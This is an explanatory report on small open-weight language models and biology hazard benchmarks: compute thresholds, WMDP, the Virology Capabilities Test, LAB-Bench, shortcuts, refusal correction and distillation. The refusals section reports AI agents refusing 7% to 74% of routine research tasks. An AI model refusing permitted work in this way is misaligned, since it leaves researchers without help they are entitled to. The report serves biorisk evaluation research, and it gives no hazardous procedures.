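# Small open language models and earlier frontier scores on biology hazard tests

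## Small open models, frontier models and training compute

Small open-weight language models are AI systems that anyone can download and run on a single consumer graphics card. Since 2024, they have reached scores on some biology tests that only the largest commercial models had reached before. Nobody can safely test a dangerous capability such as helping someone make a pathogen, so developers and governments use such tests as hazard proxies, which measure related knowledge or skill.

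Several laws rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need oversight. The two main legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If a model trained with far less compute than that scores as well on a biology test as one of the world's best models did some months earlier, that raises the question of which models these laws still cover and whether they are still the ones that need oversight.

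### Parameters, tokens and open weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a piece of text, in English on average somewhat shorter than a word. The output also depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. Training adjusts them in small steps until the model's predictions fit the training text. Model names often include the number of parameters. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion.

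*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) divides a model into its training data, code and weights, and uses "open-weight" only for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and train further. Open source in the strict sense also requires the data and the code. The user of an open-weight model usually lacks both and so cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but can cheaply change how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can monitor use, refuse customers or withdraw the model. It loses these controls once the weights are public, because anyone with a copy can run the model and redistribute the weights. Licence terms are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* cites, for example, the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

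A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but stopped being one long ago. In late 2026, Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor*, a Spanish article on small models, gave Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.2 as the obvious examples of systems that a model on a home computer cannot match. Both are closed. Chinese developers have released more of their best models openly than American developers have, but not all of them. Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed and promised smaller versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

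Some open models are large. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, too many for any home computer to hold.

### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parallel blocks, called "experts", and uses a small routing component to select a few of them for each token. It therefore has both a total parameter count and a smaller active count. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose name includes both figures, has 35 billion parameters in total and activates 3 billion of them at a time, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks*.

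The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, since any expert may be needed for the next token and all must be kept in memory, while the active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Another Alibaba model, described in The Decoder's article *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*, has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion. It does less arithmetic per token than a dense model with 27 billion parameters, but its weights, even in compressed form, would fill the memory of more than six top gaming graphics cards.

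A mixture-of-experts model generally does better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters and worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

### Why "small" ends at about 40 billion parameters

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI systems, calculated the limit in 2025 from the memory of the NVIDIA RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card that then cost under $2,500. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 gibibytes (GiB), the slightly larger unit in which software reports memory.

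The card's memory has to hold three things. The first is the model's parameters, or weights. Developers commonly release each one as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so 40 billion parameters need 80 gigabytes. Users therefore round them to about 4 bits each, which slightly reduces accuracy. This rounding is called quantization, and it is what "compressed" means in the phrase "fits on one card when compressed". Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter after quantization, so 40 billion parameters take about 20.1 GiB. The second is a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which takes about 6.6 GiB for a text of 8,000 tokens. The third is the supporting software, which needs about 2 GiB. The total is 28.7 GiB, which just fits. For the previous top card, the RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes, the same calculation gives a limit of about 27 billion parameters.

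The limit of 40 billion parameters is a convention based partly on engineering, and it could reasonably be higher or lower. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output. At that length the cache grows to about 15 GiB, and on the same assumptions the largest model that fits has about 25 billion parameters. Techniques for shrinking the cache recover part of the difference. A user can also run a model above the limit by keeping some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory, which slows the model, or by rounding them more coarsely, which lowers its quality.

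### Training compute: six operations per parameter per token

Researchers estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

**training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. It measures the total amount of arithmetic, not the speed. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction using about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter. The approximation leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text and is small for short texts.

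Llama 3.1 8B makes a convenient example because it is dense and because Meta gave a figure for its training data, about 15 trillion tokens. The calculation is

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

A data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for 2024, would take 57 years to do this much computation. A thousand such chips would take about three weeks. The total is about one fourteenth of the lower legal threshold and less than a hundredth of the higher one.

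A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study had found that a developer with a fixed compute budget gets the most accurate model at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers of small models deliberately train far beyond this ratio because the resulting model is cheap to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Training compute can therefore rise from one generation of small models to the next even if the parameter count stays the same.

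For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule uses the active parameter count, because inactive experts do no arithmetic. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports that the large Thinking Machines Lab model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. With the active count, the rule gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is slightly above the lower threshold, but the estimate is too rough to show whether the model exceeds it. Entering the total count by mistake would give 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

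Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a newer small model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. The rule's factor of six assumes that a model uses each active parameter once per token. If the published active parameter count includes the repeated layers only once, the rule underestimates the model's training compute, by at most a factor of three.

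The rule also counts only the operations in a model's own training run. Many small models are trained partly on text generated by a stronger model, a method known as distillation, and the rule leaves out the compute used to train that stronger model. Adjusting the parameter count does not correct this omission.

### The models, 2023 to 2026

The table lists the models that matter most for the comparison. Apart from GPT-4 they are all small and open-weight.

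| Released | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | not published | not published |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 8 billion | all |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B | Alibaba | 33 billion | all |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 distillations (14B and 32B) | DeepSeek | 15 and 33 billion | all |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 33 billion | all |
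| April 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 31 billion | 3 billion |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 22 billion | 3.6 billion |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion | 3 billion |
| November 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | 26 billion | 3 billion |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion | 3 billion |

GPT-4 is the usual starting point for comparisons, although OpenAI has never disclosed its size. Epoch AI lists 1.8 trillion parameters without giving a source, so the figure is best treated as a widely repeated rumour. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 represent small models before reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then added reasoning to existing Qwen and Llama models by training them further on worked solutions from R1, its large reasoning model. These DeepSeek-R1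 distillations were followed within the year by Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b, both with reasoning built in.

By the end of 2026 several developers were competing for the lead among small models. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August, derives from a closed Meta model and needs a single graphics card, according to Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Mini about 26 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Xataka reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, rated it level with Qwen3.8-27B, a popular dense model from Alibaba. Inkling 2 Mini takes up about 20 gigabytes, so it fits easily on a 32-gigabyte card. Two weeks after its release, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba says the new model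 beats both Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B on most tests and that a compressed version runs on one card, according to *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Small models' progress is easiest to see on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry on which guessing earns 25%. In the data that Epoch AI compiled, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%, and a year later Llama 3.1 8B scored 26%, barely above chance. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% in September 2024, matching the score of Anthropic's closed Claude 3 Opus from February of that year. The 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation scored 62% in January 2025, matching the best result of OpenAI's closed o1-mini from the previous September. Alibaba reports 86% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one point more than Epoch AI records for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025.

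This last comparison is the weakest, because developers' own figures tend to be slightly higher than those of outside testers. Epoch AI adds that small open models are more likely than large ones to have had their training tuned to particular benchmarks, so models with equal scores may still differ in everyday use. GPQA Diamond also covers physics and chemistry, so a small model could match an earlier frontier model's overall score while doing worse on the biology questions.

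## The biology tests used as stand-ins for hazardous capability

To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, AI companies mostly use tests other than GPQA Diamond, which was not designed to measure biological hazards. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that the three most common were the biology and chemistry parts of the WMDP benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of LAB-Bench. These benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program can mark automatically, differ so much in content and format that a small model may match an older frontier model on one and score far below it on another.

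### GPQA and MMLU

The full GPQA set has 448 four-option questions that specialists wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test for another purpose, gives its human baselines. People with a PhD in the relevant field, or working towards one, scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions the experts later identified as flawed. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with free access to the web.

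GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The 65% expert score does not apply to Diamond, because the experts whose answers decided which questions stayed in scored 100% on them by construction. Biology makes up roughly a tenth of Diamond by the usual count, so a single question moves a biology-only score by about five percentage points. A small model that trails a frontier model by ten points on those questions has answered about two fewer correctly.

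Scores from different testers are not interchangeable. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives GPT-4's original score on Diamond as 39%, while Epoch AI recorded 31% for the June 2023 version. Differences in model version and prompt wording can produce a gap this large.

MMLU is an older and broader exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, including college biology and virology. It also has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The questions of both tests are public, so they may end up in a model's training data.

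*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks. The best models beat the expert baseline on GPQA's biology questions, and MMLU's biology questions showed signs of saturation, which is when the best models score too close to the maximum for a test to separate them. GPQA as a whole has since become "clearly saturated", according to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*.

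### WMDP: knowledge close to the hazardous kind

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public set of questions meant to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions were also meant as a target for research on unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. Publishing a list of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, borders on it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and for biology and chemistry two more judged whether it was too sensitive to publish.

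All questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Li and colleagues count 1,520 questions in the biology part, WMDP-Bio, while Ho and Berg count 1,273. Later studies generally use the 1,273 figure. The human baseline that Ho and Berg plot for the test comes from a separate study published in 2025.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, using a private test of 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. Two open models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence for using WMDP-Bio as a proxy, but the private questions came from the same writing process. The result also provides little evidence about whether a high score goes with any ability to carry out a task.

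According to "The WMDP Benchmark", a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps. Ho and Berg add that many of the questions resemble a science quiz. Scores left little room for improvement from the start. Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, scored 76.3% in the original paper. By 2025, Justen, and separately Ho and Berg, counted WMDP-Bio among the tests near or at saturation.

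### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the pandemic-prevention group SecureBio, is closer to laboratory work. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that much of the success of laboratory work depends on finding out why an experiment went wrong, which exam questions don't test. This often takes tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up from colleagues and practice and rarely write down.

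SecureBio recruited virologists with almost six years of graduate-level research experience on average. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous. It covers standard methods that laboratories routinely use for beneficial research, so it measures expertise that could be used for good or harm.

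Ho and Berg note that SecureBio recommends a multiple-response format, in which the model must select all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones. With five statements there are 2^5 = 32 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to each person's speciality. A few virologists agreed on the official answer to each question, so this baseline measures how often one specialist agrees completely with several others under strict marking, not how often experts can solve their laboratory problems. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected. It also found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the official answer, which may mean that some official answers are wrong.

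Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, which SecureBio found was higher than any expert's score on the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the latest result, about 61% for the flagship model that OpenAI released in November.

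VCT is still limited to single exchanges, in which the model receives all the necessary information and answers once, as Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work. A researcher with a failed experiment would have to work out which information matters and ask again if the first suggestion did not help.

### LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, measures how useful a model is as an assistant in ordinary biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover finding information in papers and databases, reading figures and tables, handling DNA sequences, troubleshooting protocols and planning molecular cloning. Companies report scores on some of these parts in their biorisk evaluations, although FutureHouse did not design them for that purpose. Ho and Berg are particularly doubtful about the protocol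 part, because FutureHouse inserted artificial errors into published protocols and someone with bad intentions could look up the correct versions.

The best models' scores vary widely across the parts of the benchmark. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the original team's successor, reports several cases of near saturation or better-than-human scores. Models have passed the human level on the cloning questions, although the original study attached caveats to that human baseline. The database questions remain difficult even for current models.

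LABBench2 has more than 1,900 public tasks. It replaces most of the earlier version's multiple-choice questions with open answers and often requires the model to find the right paper or file before answering. Across the kinds of task that both versions cover, models score 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new one. The change in format accounts for part of the drop, but many questions are also new and harder, so the comparison does not isolate the format's effect.

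The table compares the tests, with the position of the best models in the last column.

| Test | Skill | Questions and format | Score from guessing | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 198, about a tenth in biology; one of four options | 25% | saturated |
| MMLU, biology subjects | textbook knowledge | one of four options | 25% | near saturation |
| WMDP-Bio | knowledge close to hazardous topics | 1,273; one of four options | 25% | near saturation |
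| VCT | virology troubleshooting | 322; select every correct statement | about 3% with five statements | about 61% |
| LAB-Bench | everyday research tasks | multiple choice | depends on the number of options | from weak to near saturation |

### How the choice of test decides the finding

A good small model and a frontier model are likely to get similar scores on WMDP-Bio, whatever the real difference between them, because the small model's score leaves little room for a higher one. The same two models can score far apart on VCT, where even the best model misses about two questions in five. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about real-world risk than the other two tests because it covers practical knowledge relevant to work with viruses. A finding that small models have "caught up in biology" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it comes from.

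The ranking of frontier models depends on the test. According to SecureBio's report, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than the earlier GPT-6 Astra on VCT and slightly higher on a similar test about human pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology methods and highly specialised biological knowledge.

### Saturation

A model can beat the experts without saturating the test. Justen measures progress relative to the experts as

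(model score − expert score) / (1 − expert score),

which is 0 for a model at the expert level and 1 for a perfect score. With 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 22.1% for the virologists, the result on VCT is 0.39 / 0.78 = 0.5, halfway between the experts and a perfect score. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models called VCT saturated because a model had passed the experts. Ho and Berg objected that the highest score at the time was only 43.8%, and the gain of about 17 points since then bears them out.

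On a saturated test, the total score also hides differences on the few questions that are still hard. A hypothetical test has 1,000 questions, 900 of them easy and 100 hard. Two models each answer 98% of the easy questions correctly, but one answers 60% of the hard ones and the other only 20%. Their totals are 94.2% and 90.2%, a gap that looks negligible although the first model solves three times as many hard questions as the second.

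In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks no longer provide information about the models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. If small models have mainly caught up on the easy questions, comparing total scores will overstate how close they are.

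Saturation also affects comparisons over time, because once all frontier models score near the maximum, a small model that scores as high appears to match the newest of them. A fairer comparison uses a test on which the frontier models of the relevant period still scored in the middle of the range.

### Questions that models can answer from the options alone

Multiple-choice questions often contain clues that have nothing to do with the subject. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). Someone who knew no biology could therefore beat the 25% expected from random guessing by always picking the longest option. Options such as "All of the above" are also correct most of the time.

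The same study tested a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. To rule out lucky guesses, the study presented each question's four options in all 24 possible orders, and the model answered 172 questions correctly in every order. When shown only the options, without the questions, the model still chose the right answer in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172, or 23%.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used three models to look for questions that could be answered from the options alone. For 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%), all three models chose the correct answer. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on fewer than 2%. O'Brien and colleagues put the remaining 868 questions into a more robust version of the test.

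*BenchMarker* (2026), a study of flaws in multiple-choice tests, shows that a model given only the answer options can sometimes reconstruct the missing question and answer it with real knowledge rather than a superficial clue. Some of the 405 questions may therefore still test knowledge of biology.

Even so, shortcuts can raise the lowest score a model is likely to get. A model that answered all 405 of these questions correctly from clues and guessed on the rest would score about 49%. Shortcuts also make models look more alike. If two models both answer the 405 questions correctly and differ by 10 points on the whole test, they differ by almost 15 points on the other 868. The format can therefore partly explain both a small model's lead over chance on WMDP-Bio and its closeness to a frontier model.

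VCT seems less affected by shortcuts. SecureBio made a second version, VCT-v2, that is more resistant to them, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. If the two versions are about equally difficult, shortcuts explain little of that model's original score, though a small model could still depend on them more.

### Refusals

Developers of closed models train them to refuse hazardous requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers. If a tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the model's score will understate its knowledge. An open-weight model run on a home computer runs without the classifiers on its developer's servers. An uncorrected comparison can therefore make the small model look closer to the closed one than it is.

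Refusals can have a very large effect on scores. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused almost none. If refusals count as errors, a hypothetical model that refuses 35% of the questions and answers 65% of the rest correctly scores 42%.

SecureBio therefore publishes refusal-corrected scores, which leave out the refused questions:

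corrected score = correct answers / questions answered.

In the example, the correction restores the 65%. It assumes that the refused questions were about as difficult as the answered ones, but models do not refuse at random. Opus 4's corrected score is also based on less than a tenth of the test. SecureBio marks such results on its charts. For several of SecureBio's assessments, OpenAI also gave it versions of its models with the classifiers switched off, which avoids part of the problem.

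A model's name is not enough to interpret its score, because versions of the same model can differ greatly. On one of SecureBio's agent tests, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers refused 2.1% of the requests. OpenAI changed the model after SecureBio reported this, and the updated variant refused all of them.

Refusals also affect tests of harmless biology. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the biology software company LatchBio tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks, and many refused these at least as often as tasks with hidden hazards. The figures come from the company's own benchmark, but they suggest that testers should also check for refusals on tests such as LAB-Bench.

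The right score depends on the purpose of the comparison. Corrected scores are better for comparing what two models know, but a comparison of how much they could help a member of the public should count the closed model's refusals.

### Epoch AI's review of the companies' evaluations

Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about their biorisk evaluations by June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Most of the others were red teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model, or trials that compare people with access to a model to people with only the internet.

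The companies described many of these other evaluations so briefly that outsiders could not tell what the results meant. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline. Taken literally, the threshold was 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether the scale went above 100%. Some secrecy is justified because details could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg thought this could not explain all the omissions.

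Four of the eight companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had released no information on whether they had tested for biorisk. Alibaba and DeepSeek also make many of the leading small models. Biology scores for these models have to come mainly from outside testers, who can use only the tests available to them. Ho and Berg noted that results for one company's model on another company's private test are rare. Comparisons between small and frontier models therefore tend to rely on public benchmarks, most of which have saturated.

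In their review, Ho and Berg also considered the objection that written tests miss the hardest parts of making a weapon. These include bench skills learned through practice and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and difficult to set up unnoticed. They thought the objection had some force but might overstate these obstacles, since many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that the results made the risk plausible enough to justify Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

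### SecureBio's dashboard and the Bio Capabilities Index

Some of these problems come from comparing results that different testers obtained in different ways. SecureBio addresses this by running each test with the same settings for every model. Its public dashboard, "Trends in Biology", contains its results for models from nine companies over more than three years. The dashboard has more than a dozen measures, including VCT, agent tests and a test of how well models refuse hazardous requests while answering harmless ones.

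The dashboard also combines results into a single Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio calculates it with the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so models can be compared on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. This makes the index less vulnerable to saturation than any single test, because harder tests still separate the best models after easier ones no longer do.

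An index is less useful for identifying what a small model lacks. Good recall can offset weak troubleshooting in the total, so two models with the same index value may differ in the skill that matters most for misuse. Seeing that difference requires the individual test scores.

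## How distillation and reasoning training raise a small model's scores

The DeepSeek-R1 distillation built on Qwen2.5 32B scores 15 points higher than Qwen2.5 32B on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, although the two models have the same number of parameters and the same general training. The gain comes from a comparatively short second stage of training. A model picks up most of its factual knowledge in the first stage, pre-training, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text. In the second stage, post-training, the developer uses far less text to train the model to follow instructions or work through problems in steps. Distillation and reasoning training usually belong to this second stage.

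How much distillation and reasoning training can help a small model in biology depends on why it gets a question wrong. Better reasoning can fix the error if the model knows the relevant facts but fails to combine them, but longer reasoning helps little if the model never learned those facts.

### How the teacher learned to reason

The teacher of the best-known distillations, DeepSeek's R1, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. In this method a model attempts a task, receives a score (the reward) and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program checked the final answers and the format, and nothing marked the steps in between. The training then compared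 each solution with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

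R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model began to write longer solutions, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. Its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek made R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with training on readable examples. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 59.1% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same pre-training but no comparable reasoning training.

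Reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Many biology questions have no answer that a simple rule can verify.

### Distillation step by step

Distillation passes the result on to a smaller model without repeating the trial and error:

1. The developer collects questions, preferably with known answers.
2. The teacher writes several solutions to each, including its intermediate steps.
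3. The developer discards solutions with wrong answers, and often those that are repetitive or hard to read.
4. The student trains on the remaining text, learning to predict each token of the teacher's solution from the question and the tokens before it.

The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's solution and p is the probability that the student gives to the next one. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Pre-training uses the same loss, so only the text is different.

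This version uses one token at each position, the one the teacher happened to write. A richer version compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token v:

loss = Σ q(v) × log [q(v) / p(v)],

where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the teacher gives "protein" a probability of 0.6 and "enzyme" 0.3. If the teacher's text continues with "protein", the student trained on the text sees only that word. The student trained on the probabilities also learns that "enzyme" was a reasonable continuation.

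Distillation by matching the teacher's probabilities requires the teacher's full output at each position and, in its simplest form, a shared token vocabulary. Training on the teacher's text requires only the text, so a developer can use a closed model through its ordinary paid service if the service shows the model's reasoning.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distillations

DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 text examples. An intermediate version of R1 wrote the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, producing several solutions to each question. DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and came partly from the data DeepSeek had used for DeepSeek-V3.

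The total was 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens. Three quarters were mathematics or programming. Only 10,124, or 1.3%, were in the science and engineering category, which includes biology. Those examples add up to about 50 million tokens, too few to teach a model much biology that was not already in the trillions of tokens used for its pre-training.

DeepSeek trained the six students, which were existing Qwen and Llama models, on the 800,000 examples for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives the GPQA Diamond scores that DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares three of the students with the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same models.

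| Student | Ordinary version | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | no direct comparison | 33.8% |
| Qwen 7B | no direct comparison | 49.1% |
| Llama 8B | 32.8% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| Llama 70B | no direct comparison | 65.2% |

Distillation added 12 to 17 points where a comparison is possible. All six students scored below their teacher's 71.5%, and the smaller Qwen students were further behind than the larger ones. The 70-billion-parameter student is too large to count as a small model here. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so they are poor evidence of how distillation affects performance in biology.

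DeepSeek tried to keep GPQA's public questions out of its training text by removing passages that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question, but acknowledged that this cannot catch paraphrases. Paraphrased questions left in the text could raise a model's absolute scores, but they explain less of the difference between two versions of one model, since both had the same pre-training.

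### Why Epoch AI has a lower score for the 14-billion student

Epoch AI lists the 32-billion-parameter student at 62%, which agrees with DeepSeek's figure, but it lists the 14-billion-parameter student at 48%, while DeepSeek reports 59.1%. That gap is about 22 of the 198 questions.

Part of any such difference is due to chance. Reasoning models choose each token partly at random, so a second run gives different answers. For a model that scores about 59%, the standard deviation between single runs on 198 questions is at most 3.5 points. DeepSeek reduced this noise by averaging 64 answers per question, and Alibaba by averaging 10. Chance is unlikely to explain an 11-point gap.

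Test settings can have larger effects. DeepSeek found that always choosing the most probable token makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more and gives unstable results, so it tested with some randomness. It also allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. With a lower limit, a model may run out of tokens before it answers, and the question then counts as wrong. The wording of the prompt, or how a program extracts the final answer, can also lower a score.

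The 48% looks too low, though nothing in Epoch AI's table identifies the cause. It would mean that distillation raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by less than three points, while the same examples raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by more than twelve. Both distilled models also score 74% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in Epoch AI's data.

Smaller disagreements are common. Epoch AI lists 59% for QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, while Alibaba lists 65.6%. For Qwen3-14B, Epoch AI lists 60% and Alibaba lists 64%.

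### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher model. It applied reinforcement learning to the pre-trained Qwen2.5 32B for more than 10,000 steps, using questions from mathematics, programming and science. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the resulting model scored 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, while the distilled model of the same size scored 62.1%. The gap was much wider on the 2024 AIME, where they scored 47.0% and 72.6% respectively.

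Early attempts at reinforcement learning on still smaller models, a dense one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts one with 16 billion, failed to improve AIME scores, and the models' answers became longer and more repetitive. A likely reason is that weak models rarely find a correct solution by trial and error, so reinforcement learning has little to reward. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics raised its AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version of that model.

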